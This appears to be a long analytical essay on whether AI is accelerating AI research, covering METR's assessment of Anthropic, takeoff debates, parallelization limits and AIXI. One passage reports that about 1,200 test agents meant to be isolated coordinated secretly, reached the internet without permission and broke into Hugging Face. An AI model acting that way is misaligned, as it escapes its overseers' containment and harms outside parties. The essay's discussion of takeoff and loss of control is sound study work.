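A more direct approach is to measure how quickly the models themselves get better. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used confidential company data to do this. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. From August to October, METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. The records covered unreleased models, though METR did not try them itself. METR received no payment except free use of Anthropic's AI.

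The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark stops measuring progress once models get nearly everything right, but a combined index can track progress from easy tests to harder ones. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

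Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from other companies, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. That may be because the earlier scores of Anthropic's models were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. From the benchmark data alone, a reader could reasonably conclude that progress had sped up, but not that its pace had doubled.

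METR had other evidence too. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help competitors speed up. METR acknowledged that this makes readers rely on its judgement more than is ideal. An outside group with this much access is more credible than a company reporting on itself, but nobody else can check METR's conclusion.

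METR also made a rough guess that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the earlier pace. If the true figure is 1.4 times, AI alone would have raised it to only about 1.3 times.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Staff growth is harder to rule out, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas, which could have had a large effect. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 but a smaller one by October 2026.

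The estimate also covers only tasks that people can specify clearly and grade, and even these are becoming harder to use as tests. Models increasingly get near-perfect scores on Anthropic's benchmarks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, another METR publication, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

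Anthropic's private estimate was close to METR's. Brinsa compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version says that AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version puts the central estimate just below two and says the true figure could plausibly be higher. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling that is plausibly due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

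### One jump or a faster climb

Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year, and one year it rises by 30. Progress may have become twice as fast, or one unusually good model may have added 15 points while the underlying pace stayed the same. The next year, the index would rise by 30 points in the first case and 15 in the second.

The obvious candidate for such a jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an online analysis of the model, cites signs that it belongs to a new and larger class of models. If the jump came from using an unusual amount of computation in training, later models might return to a slower pace. But METR, which had access to training records, found that computation did not grow faster than before. This is evidence against that explanation, at least for the period as a whole.

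The same analysis raises the possibility that Anthropic tunes its models to its internal benchmarks, which would make the jump look larger than it was. This is nearly the opposite of the suggestion that Anthropic tunes to benchmarks less than other companies do, and the public data aren't enough to tell which is right. Ramez Naam, the engineer who argued that chips had helped improve chips for years without a hard takeoff, reported using Claude Opus to rescale Mythos Preview's score. Rescaling can change how large the jump appears, but results from later models are needed to tell whether the pace of improvement has changed.

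Some of those later models were not public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no change of pace afterwards. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, but they don't rule out a jump followed by faster progress. dprkay (2026), in a set of forum comments titled *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart that way, with progress after the jump at 1.63 times the earlier pace, and found that it matched the data quite well. If this is right, part of the past year's gain won't be repeated, although progress is still clearly faster than it was.

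Progress can also speed up because people invent something. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated since 2023. The best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They brought a one-off jump, and have since improved about two to three times as fast as other models. METR's baseline period began six months before OpenAI announced its first reasoning model in September 2024, so the baseline may include some of the earlier, slower progress. METR lists an unusually slow baseline as one reason its estimate could be too high.

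### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress would require a much larger increase in the speed of researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The argument has three steps:

1. Models improve because of better software and because of more training computation. If the two contribute equally and computation grows no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total (half of 3 plus half of 1 is 2). If software contributes two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.
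2. Better software takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these are equally important, progress depends on the square root of labour, so making it three times as fast with the same chips takes nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. After several months at the new pace, researchers need an even larger speed-up just to keep it going.

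Cotra estimates about ten times as much labour, with wide uncertainty. This is more like giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes for everyone else than giving each one nine new colleagues, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

In informal polls on the company's messaging system, Anthropic staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra notes the agreement, but the staff voted with emoji and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The staff estimate is also much higher than the 2.5 times that Kwa inferred from code written only a few months earlier. Better models may explain part of the difference, but the calculation is very sensitive to the estimate it starts from. If Anthropic's overall pace has risen by 1.4 times instead of doubling, the first two steps, with software and computation contributing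 equally, require software to improve 1.8 times as fast and labour to increase about 3.2 times, which is not far from Kwa's estimate.

This argument can also make AI's contribution look less impressive. If ten times as much labour only doubles the rate at which models improve, other inputs already hold progress back heavily, and even large further increases in labour will have a limited effect.

### Problems with a score and problems without one

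The best AI systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days. In 2023, according to Chan and colleagues, AI could do only tasks that took people seconds. In April 2026, an automated researcher produced better solutions than human experts did to weak-to-strong supervision, the AI safety problem of how to train a strong model well when its only teacher is a weaker model. Another system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, although workshops usually have lower standards than the conferences.

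GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which require finding out what went wrong in a piece of research. Experienced researchers can complete these tasks, though they may need hours or days. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, entirely on its own, to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life", early indications that it might soon.

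Whether a task has a clear measure of success can't fully explain the difference. In the weak-to-strong problem, a test of the trained model gives a score, so an automated researcher can try a hundred methods and keep the one that scores highest. But a debugging task also has a clear result, since the fault is either gone or still there.

A more likely explanation is that the two kinds of task give different amounts of information along the way. When a method raises a score from 60 to 62, the researcher learns that similar methods are worth trying. A researcher whose repair fails usually learns much less about how close it came, and has to form a theory of what is wrong and then think of an experiment that would reveal it. Faults are easier to fix when they resemble ones the model has seen before. This would explain why OpenAI's staff also report that agents are excellent at troubleshooting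 its research systems. Researchers there now post fewer requests for technical help, and one support team has stopped its drop-in sessions because so few people came.

People also chose the problem in these successes, deciding that weak-to-strong supervision was worth studying and how to measure progress on it. AI has some ability to make this kind of judgement. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which models predicted better than experts, in some situations, which research ideas would work and which next steps were worth taking. However, picking the best idea from a list is easier than coming up with a good one.

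An automated researcher could partly make up for poor judgement by trying more ideas. If one in five of a good researcher's ideas works but only one in 50 of an agent's does, the agent can find as many good ideas by running ten times as many experiments. This is practical when an experiment takes a minute on one chip, but not when each one needs a thousand chips for a week. Some of the most important questions in AI research, such as whether a new design still works in a very large model, may need experiments of that size.

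### What researchers expected in 2025

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, shortly before the acceleration that METR measured. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

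Seventeen described a similar path to automation. AI would first speed up researchers who still checked all of its work, then handle parts of a project under human direction, and finally run whole cycles of research by itself. OpenAI's figures from 2026 fit the middle of this path. Agents now do tasks that would take a person hours or days, but people choose the tasks and often have to intervene.

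The interviewees disagreed about what would happen once AI could do the whole job. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The company researchers may have been better informed, since they can see models before release. But people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to join those companies, so the difference is hard to interpret.

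The sample is also unlikely to represent the field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to take part. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement and intelligence explosions, and another ten through referrals and professional contacts. People who have written about a risk, or whose friends think about it a lot, are more likely to consider it urgent. The interviews are therefore more useful for showing why participants held their views than for showing how common those views are.

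Of the twenty participants who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that could help with AI research, ten expected companies to keep them for internal use, six thought it would depend on the circumstances, and four expected public release. Reasons for keeping the models internal included staying ahead of competitors and saving chips for the company's own research. Companies have since sold access to very capable models, but METR's analysis also depended on stronger ones that Anthropic was using before the public could.

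### How near the loop is to sustaining itself

AI can make a laboratory work twice as fast without starting an intelligence explosion. Research speeds up at first even if diminishing returns later shrink the gains, so a measured speed-up doesn't show whether the cycle of AI improving AI can sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues judged in July 2026 that it could not yet do so. Chan and colleagues, who cite their work, think newer systems are probably approaching that point. METR's later finding at Anthropic makes it more plausible that the point is close, but doesn't show that Anthropic has reached it. METR estimated how fast models are improving, while the loop depends on how much each improvement adds to that speed.

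Estimating that would require knowing how the speed-up changes from one generation of models to the next, and how much a company spends on staff, experiments and running its research agents. Companies publish little of this. The material Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment included estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks, which are among the information outsiders would need most.

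Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI progress have risen quickly. Mowshowitz recalls that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In September, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and six weeks later METR estimated it at about two times. The estimates may have risen because research was accelerating, because the evidence got better, or both. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Chan and colleagues cite slower, tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

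Both forecasts assume that no obstacle arises. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This is one of the most important findings in the assessment, and one of the hardest to evaluate because the analysis behind it is among the parts Anthropic removed.

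## Whether a collective of AI systems could take off

The current argument for an intelligence explosion combines a society of many minds with a single mind that rewrites itself, though people often present these as rival routes to superintelligence. Chan and colleagues describe an automated workforce of millions of researchers, which is a collective even if every member is a copy of the same model. They estimate that at full automation, today's pace of efficiency gains would enlarge this workforce a hundredfold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

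This kind of takeoff would not confirm the emergence claim, because every system in the workforce could already do an expert's job. Emergence would matter earlier, if a network of narrower systems became able to do AI research that none could do alone.

### Four combinations

A takeoff can happen inside one project or across the whole economy, and in either case it can be fast or slow. Yudkowsky expected a fast takeoff in one project, while Hanson expected one across the economy, mainly through software copies of human brains. Hanson thought the change might take several years and guessed that world output would then double every week to month.

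Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) argues for a slow, dispersed takeoff, on the grounds that nearly all AI advances have been tiny steps and that scarce computing power would limit even a perfect design. It also allows that a slow takeoff could happen in one place if a government took over the research and kept it secret, as the United States did with the atomic bomb.

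| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| In one project | Yudkowsky expects it, and Chan and colleagues consider it possible | Center on Long-Term Risk considers it possible under government secrecy |
| Across the economy | Hanson expects it | Center on Long-Term Risk considers it likeliest |

Drexler's network of services and the society of people and agents that Evans and colleagues foresee both belong in the bottom row, but neither depends on a particular speed.

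A collective of AI agents that starts inside one company could spread beyond it without anyone choosing that. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave hacking tests to roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

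### The dispute over locality

Hanson decided that "the real sticking point" in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky was locality, the question of whether the gains from AI improving AI stay with the project that makes them. He distinguished an AI's architecture, its most basic design, from its content, the many small pieces of knowledge and skill that developers can add or replace. If AIs improve mostly by accumulating content, and developers share standards, the developers can trade improvements. The whole industry might grow very quickly, but no project would get far ahead.

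Hanson's test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team should use computers to build tools that would help it build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding a few years later and never came close to a dominant position. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the feedback had been too weak, because the team's inventions did little to speed up its later ones.

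Hanson also doubted that a few brilliant ideas could be enough. Twenty insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million. But an AI that started below the level of one person would have to become more than eight billion times as effective to match the world's population. The essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk cites a related argument by Hall, who thought such an AI would do better to specialise and sell its services than to compete with the entire world economy.

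Yudkowsky argued that human-level skill at a job like biology research depends on a whole mind, which could then learn many other jobs. He compared an AI with such skill in only one field to a global economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. He therefore didn't expect an economy of specialist AIs that matched a person's abilities only collectively.

He also thought that AIs would find it hard to trade what they learned. In 2008, a programmer could buy a database of chess games but not another program's understanding of chess. Even two AIs running the same code might form different internal concepts of an apple after seeing one, and AIs with different designs would have far less in common. Each AI would find it easier to learn for itself, so its improvements would not spread to the others.

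A small lead could then become decisive. A 50% improvement in a laboratory changes little for years when using it requires a new factory. But if the improvement immediately made all the inventor's later research 50% faster, competitors might never catch up.

Yudkowsky thought people could still lose control even if Hanson was right about locality. AIs might trade improvements among themselves, but biological brains couldn't use them, so humanity would be like a country in which nobody can invest. Hanson replied that AIs would need laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and that it would be hard to exterminate people without endangering those institutions. His reply depends on the AIs still needing the same institutions that protect people.

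### What has happened since 2008

Hanson was right that small improvements matter a great deal. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the gains in AI's efficiency to the accumulation of many incremental changes rather than to a few breakthroughs. But Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture, and he had hopes for Cyc, Lenat's hand-built collection of common-sense knowledge. Yet today's most general systems learned mainly from raw text. Yudkowsky was right that a system with broad skill in one field would probably have it in many, but wrong to expect that a small group of programmers could provide what such a system needed in its early stages.

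The barriers to trade are also lower than he expected. Most leading models use the same basic network design, and agents can exchange ordinary text. Anyone can copy a model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training. But he made an exception for near-identical AIs that someone had designed to share what they learn. A laboratory's automated workforce would fit that exception well, because its members could share everything with one another while the company kept it from competitors.

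Copying also makes the eight-billionfold gap look smaller. If one company could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers as soon as a model reached expert level, copying would supply most of the increase, and about nine more doublings the rest. This comparison favours the AI, since researchers in a data centre can't farm, mine or build houses, and rivals could make copies too.

Rivals have sometimes caught up within months. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model in September 2024, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a reasoning model with comparable results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all now use AI throughout their research, so the feedback loop is not exclusive to one company.

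Falling prices suggest that older abilities spread quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite two estimates of how fast the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen, one of five- to tenfold a year and one of thirteenfold. At the faster rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $6 in two years. They expect this kind of work to become a commodity sold by interchangeable suppliers. But falling prices don't show how soon a rival can match today's best systems, and in contests such as cyber-defence, only the best may be good enough.

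A takeoff could also turn a short lead into a large one, as Ord warns. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, software doubles in efficiency nine times in about 17 months, each time faster than the last. If a rival followed the same path four months behind, the leader's software would be less than twice as efficient as the rival's at the start, but more than 20 times as efficient by the ninth doubling.

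The record since 2008 therefore supports Hanson's view of ordinary conditions, in which several companies stay close and improvements spread. It is much weaker evidence about a period of very fast progress, when a leader would have more to gain from secrecy and competitors would have less time to copy. Companies already keep their most informative methods private, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment.

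### A thousand times as many researchers

A large workforce matters only if its members can do useful work at the same time. In the growth equation, the exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. Suppose automation takes a laboratory from 1,000 researchers to 1,000,000 of the same ability, with everything else unchanged:

| λ | Increase in effective research input | How many times as many researchers it takes to double the input |
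|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 times | 2 |
| 0.7 | 126 times | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 32 times | 4 |
| 0.3 | 8 times | 10 |

At λ = 0.3, the average member of the larger group contributes less than 1% of what each of the original thousand did. Economists call this decline the stepping-on-toes effect. Even so, eight times the research input would initially let the laboratory make a year's progress in about six and a half weeks.

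Faster researchers avoid part of this problem. If λ is 0.5, replacing 100 researchers with 10,000 multiplies their effective input by ten. If the original 100 could think and work 100 times as fast, and experiments were instant, they would do 100 times as much research. Yudkowsky similarly objected that ten thousand researchers can't do in a year what a hundred can do in a century. AI can run faster as well as in more copies, so counting only the copies could understate its effect.

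However, if a project needs 20 week-long experiments and each design depends on the previous result, it takes at least 20 weeks, no matter how many researchers there are or how fast they think. Some calculations also have to happen in order. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that some problems in mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and decision-making are inherently sequential, so running more processors in parallel can't efficiently replace the steps.

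### Trammell's ceiling

Even a low λ may be too optimistic for very large workforces. With λ = 0.3, the equation implies that a laboratory could do a thousand times as much research with ten billion times as many researchers. Trammell finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to identify, make and test each improvement, usually over several rounds.

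Trammell's full paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, therefore adds a ceiling to the model. Effective research input is the number of researchers available or the number that current methods can use productively at once, whichever is smaller. Trammell calls these methods parallelization technology. They include accurate simulators, which allow many tests at the same time, and software for coordinating teams of agents. If they could support only 100,000 researchers, a laboratory with a million would gain nothing from the other 900,000 until the methods improved.

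The outcome depends on how quickly the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the workforce, the usual conclusions about an intelligence explosion still hold.
- If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing continued acceleration.

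Estimates of r above 1 therefore don't settle whether automated research would explode. A hard takeoff could still happen in the third case, because the ceiling may be far above the number of people who do AI research today, and a single large rise in the growth rate could be too much for society to handle.

AI systems doing research would be easier to coordinate than people in some ways. New copies can start with the same knowledge and read one another's code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But copies share biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

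The ceiling limits new ideas more than production, because a second identical paper adds little value while a second identical robot factory doubles the number of robots made. An economy could therefore still expand quickly by building more with existing technology.

Nobody has measured well how large a group of agents can get before extra agents mostly repeat work. Trammell proposes testing this by giving larger and larger groups the same research problem for the same length of time. The Agensh experiment was similar, and 128 agents passed about one and a half times as many tests as one agent. But the agents were rebuilding known programs, and the remaining tests may have been harder, so the result doesn't show how large a group can usefully get when doing research.

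A collective that relies on people for some of its work has another ceiling. Tadepalli calculates the most research that L people could do with unlimited AI help:

maximum research = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and there is no such substitution (σ = 0), the limit is tenfold, as in the earlier example of the 100-hour project. If σ is 0.5 instead, the limit is a hundredfold.

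### Can division of labour compound?

Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5* points out that a scientist's IQ stays much the same for life, while the scientific community accumulates knowledge and instruments that make later discoveries easier. The essay predicts that self-improving AI will resemble a faster scientific community. It may underestimate how much difference redesigning the individual AIs could make, since human scientists can't redesign themselves.

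Accumulating knowledge is different from dividing labour, though the two usually happen together. Suppose that labour is divided without any knowledge accumulating, and that each doubling in the number of agents allows enough specialisation to run 10% more agents on the same chips. A laboratory that doubles its chips has twice as many agents at first, then 2.2 times as many, then about 2.23 times, after which growth practically stops. For specialisation alone to sustain growth on a fixed number of chips, each doubling in the number of agents would have to allow at least one more doubling.

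If the agents can earn money and buy more chips, however, reinvestment can produce exponential growth even without specialisation, and any lasting gain from specialisation makes the growth accelerate. Something similar seems to have happened with people, as larger populations produced more ideas, which supported more people. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer's finding that over the past million years, the human population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size.

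Ord also considers a much weaker effect, in which each researcher's contribution to the growth of the research population is proportional only to the logarithm of that population, perhaps because researchers learn a little from one another. A population that grew from a thousand to a million in the first year would then reach a trillion in the second. Ord warns that duplicated work or ideas becoming harder to find could easily prevent this.

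The gains from division of labour could therefore compound, but mainly by helping a collective buy more hardware. Chips and power stations take years to build, so this process looks more like Hanson's accelerating economy than a takeoff within weeks.

Size alone isn't enough for a collective to take off. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Charles Jones treats long-run growth as the growth rate of research effort multiplied by the strength of the returns to it. If research effort stops growing, long-run growth eventually stops too, even with a billion researchers. Jones also finds that growth in the United States exceeded its long-run rate for more than 50 years, partly because the economy was making better use of its workers and resources. A collective of agents could similarly gain from assigning tasks better, but only until it was assigning them about as well as it could.

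### Why today's AI teams gain little from specialising

People specialise largely because learning takes so long. A chemist who wants to practise law needs years of study, so she hires a lawyer instead. But every copy of a model starts with everything the model has learned, so telling one copy to act as a chemist and another as a lawyer saves no study. One general model can also supply much of the expertise that a small group would otherwise have to hire. This weakens Anders Sandberg's argument, quoted in the essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, that small groups can't get far ahead in every field because they can't employ enough specialists.

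Parallel work helps even when the workers are identical. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy asked an agent to improve the training of a small language model. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, it tried about 700 changes in two days, using training runs of around five minutes, and found about 20 that worked together, cutting the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. With 700 chips, identical agents could have tested the same list in minutes. But if the agent used early results to choose later changes, agents testing everything at once could not have done the same.

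Karpathy also tried a team of eight agents, four built on Claude and four on OpenAI's Codex, each with its own chip. The agents tested whether a component of a small language model could be removed without making the model worse. *Karpathy's multi-agent research org experiment*, a blog post about the attempt, reports that working in parallel helped but that the agents' scientific judgement was poor. This is a second-hand account of one informal experiment, so it is weak evidence about agent teams in general.

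Poor judgement would still be hard to fix by adding more copies. Two of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed thought AI could easily produce plenty of ideas, and that the difficulty was telling good ones from bad. Another said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable. A thousand copies can propose many experiments and still all overlook the same kind of valuable idea.

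Specialisation would become more useful if agents kept what they learned from their own work, because copies with different experience would then know different things. Trammell expects further training of this kind to eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones. A company could then copy a useful skill from one agent to all its others, while other companies would have to buy the skill or discover it themselves. The change that made division of labour worthwhile could therefore also increase the largest owner's advantage.

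## What a comprehensive method for general intelligence would be, and whether one exists

Google DeepMind has a comprehensive method for games like chess and Go. Anyone with AlphaZero's training program, the rules of such a game and enough chips could produce a superhuman player without having another new idea. A comprehensive method for general intelligence would do the same for the whole range of human cognitive tasks. People who deny that one exists may mean any of three things:

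- No theory: nobody can explain what general intelligence is and work out from the explanation how to build it.
- No procedure: nobody knows a series of steps that they could count on to produce it, whether or not anyone understands why the steps work.
- Missing parts: today's systems lack particular abilities that researchers can name.

Each can be true without the others. Bakers had a reliable procedure for bread thousands of years before anyone had a theory of yeast. Physicists have understood nuclear fusion for decades, but nobody has built a fusion power station. A house without a roof is missing a part that any roofer knows how to add.

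### A formula for ideal behaviour

The best candidate for a theory is a single formula. In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an ideal agent that starts out knowing nothing about its world. At each step, the agent takes an action a, and the world returns an observation o and a numerical reward r. If the agent is at step k and the last step is m, it chooses:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−length of q)

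The last sum covers every program q that would output exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ if it received the actions a₁ … aₘ as input. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- Σ(q) 2^(−length of q) measures how plausible a sequence of events is. Each program is a hypothesis about how the world works. Every extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so simple hypotheses count for more, and programs that contradict what the agent has already seen drop out.
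- [rₖ + … + rₘ] is the total reward from now until the end.
- The alternating Σ and max signs look ahead. The agent averages over everything the world might do next, and assumes that it will choose its own best action each time.
- arg max picks the action with the highest result.

Suppose a lamp has gone on, off, on and off, and the agent can bet on what it does next. Two programs fit this record. A 10-bit program makes the lamp alternate forever, and a 15-bit program makes it stay off from now on. The shorter program has 2⁵, or 32, times the weight, so the agent assigns a probability of 32/33, or about 97%, to the lamp going on next. If the lamp stays off, the agent rules out the shorter program and changes its bet.

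Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, regard AIXI as the best current account of machine intelligence at its limit. No other agent earns a higher average reward than AIXI across all the worlds a computer could simulate, with simpler worlds given more weight. Hutter and Shane Legg, another co-author, turned this average into a measure of intelligence, by which no agent is more intelligent than AIXI.

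### Why nobody can build AIXI

AIXI would have to check infinitely many programs, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether a program will ever finish. If a program has produced nothing yet, the agent has no general way to determine whether to keep waiting. A limit on the programs' length and running time makes the calculation possible in principle. But 1,000 bits is only about 125 characters of text, and there are about 10³⁰¹ programs of that length, compared with something like 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

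Faster computers would not solve the problem. Chess also has an exact definition of ideal play, which is to choose the move that leads to the best result if both sides play perfectly afterwards. The game is finite, so a computer could follow this rule in principle. But chess programs became strong because people found ways to judge a position without playing out every continuation, and the definition doesn't provide those. Genewein and colleagues similarly note that adding computing power to brute-force search fails in almost every realistic problem, and that progress comes from making the search more efficient. Any intelligence that people can build will need a great many shortcuts, and AIXI has none because it assumes unlimited computation.

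The theory has other gaps. AIXI isn't computable, so it isn't among the programs it considers and can't model itself as part of the world, though a recent extension addresses this. Somebody also has to supply the rewards. And some critics doubt that average performance over all computable worlds is the right measure for a machine that has to work in this one.

AIXI may still help explain why current methods work. A network that predicts text well has to find compact patterns in it, so Genewein and colleagues treat large-scale training on text as a rough approximation of the last sum in AIXI's formula. Other theoretical work suggests that a system could do most of what AIXI does by predicting, with planning added. But this explanation came after the methods were developed, and Genewein and colleagues concede that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. They compare it to thermodynamics,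 which doesn't specify how to build an engine.

Scaling laws are closer to an engineering theory. They predict how much a model's errors will shrink as developers add computation, data and adjustable parameters, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes them as remarkably consistent. However, a scaling law might predict that ten times the computation will cut the error in predicting text by 10%, without indicating whether the model could run a small business. According to TechSpot, the computer scientist Stuart Russell complained that companies had invested heavily in scaling without a comparable effort to understand what was going on.

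The claim that no such theory exists therefore seems right. Researchers can define one kind of ideal intelligence exactly and predict one kind of error well, but they have nothing that connects either the definition or the predictions to a design for general intelligence.

### A design without a central formula

Yudkowsky thought in 2002 that the search for a formula was itself the mistake. Knowing that a bicycle consists of atoms doesn't tell anyone which atoms to use or where to put them, and he thought general principles of computation were just as unhelpful to someone designing a mind. His alternative was a design with five levels:

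1. Code is the program itself.
2. Sensory modalities, such as vision, process what comes in and can also produce mental images.
3. Concepts are reusable patterns that the mind abstracts from experience.
4. Thoughts combine concepts for a single occasion.
5. Deliberation strings thoughts together to solve a problem.

Such a mind would think about whether a piano fits through a doorway, for example, by combining its concepts of the two into a mental image, turning the piano in the image, and trying again if it got stuck. Earlier programs had usually left the senses out. In a semantic network, a diagram of words joined by labelled links, "piano" leads only to other words. Yudkowsky considered these networks poisonous to AI research.

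Yudkowsky expected a successful project to start building the system with crude versions of every subsystem, which would work together as a complete but "imbecilic" mind. That mind could then help with its own construction. He expected this because a designer can plan ahead and add several parts together, whereas evolution can't add a part until it is useful by itself or with parts that already exist. If an eye needed five new genes at once and each was present in 20% of a population, only one animal in 3,125 would have a complete eye.

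Nobody has turned the design into a working general AI. It describes what each level should do, but that is far from a program that does it. Forming concepts from experience, for instance, is still an open problem. The most general systems came from training one type of network, mostly to predict text, an approach close to what Yudkowsky called physics envy. He might reply that developers have been adding parts to those networks ever since.

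### How developers build a model today

Today's recipe has five main steps:

1. Pretraining. Developers train a large transformer on an enormous amount of text to predict each next token. The penalty depends on how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is 1 bit for a probability of 50%, 3 bits for 12.5%, and so on.
2. Instruction tuning. A pretrained model may respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common in its training text. Developers therefore train it further on examples of helpful answers.
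3. Reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks that a program, a person or another model can grade. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. Genewein and colleagues report that the stages after pretraining have started to match or overtake it in computation.
4. Reasoning at run time. Developers freeze the model's numbers and release it. Before answering, it can write out a long chain of reasoning, or produce several attempts and choose among them.
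5. Tools and retrieval. Software around the model lets it search for documents, run programs and keep notes.

This is a real procedure, and several companies have used it to make increasingly general models. It differs from AlphaZero's because no game exists that only a generally intelligent player could win. Developers have to choose the tasks for the reinforcement learning step, and a model can become excellent at those tasks without improving much at others. They also can't work out in advance how many tasks would be enough. Developers can use the procedure to make a better model, but they have no assurance that repeating it will produce general intelligence.

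### What the recipe seems to lack

The most obvious gap comes from freezing a model's numbers after training. A person who spends a month on a project is better at it by the end. A model may have pages of notes by then, but its network is the same as on the first day. Notes work well for facts, such as which supplier is always late, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as telling whether a design is sound.

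The natural solution is to keep training the model after release, but new training changes the same numbers that store old skills and can erase them, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers it "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He estimates that language models account for roughly a quarter of intelligence, and he has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. He argues that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so no training run can prepare an agent for everything, and the agent has to keep correcting itself.

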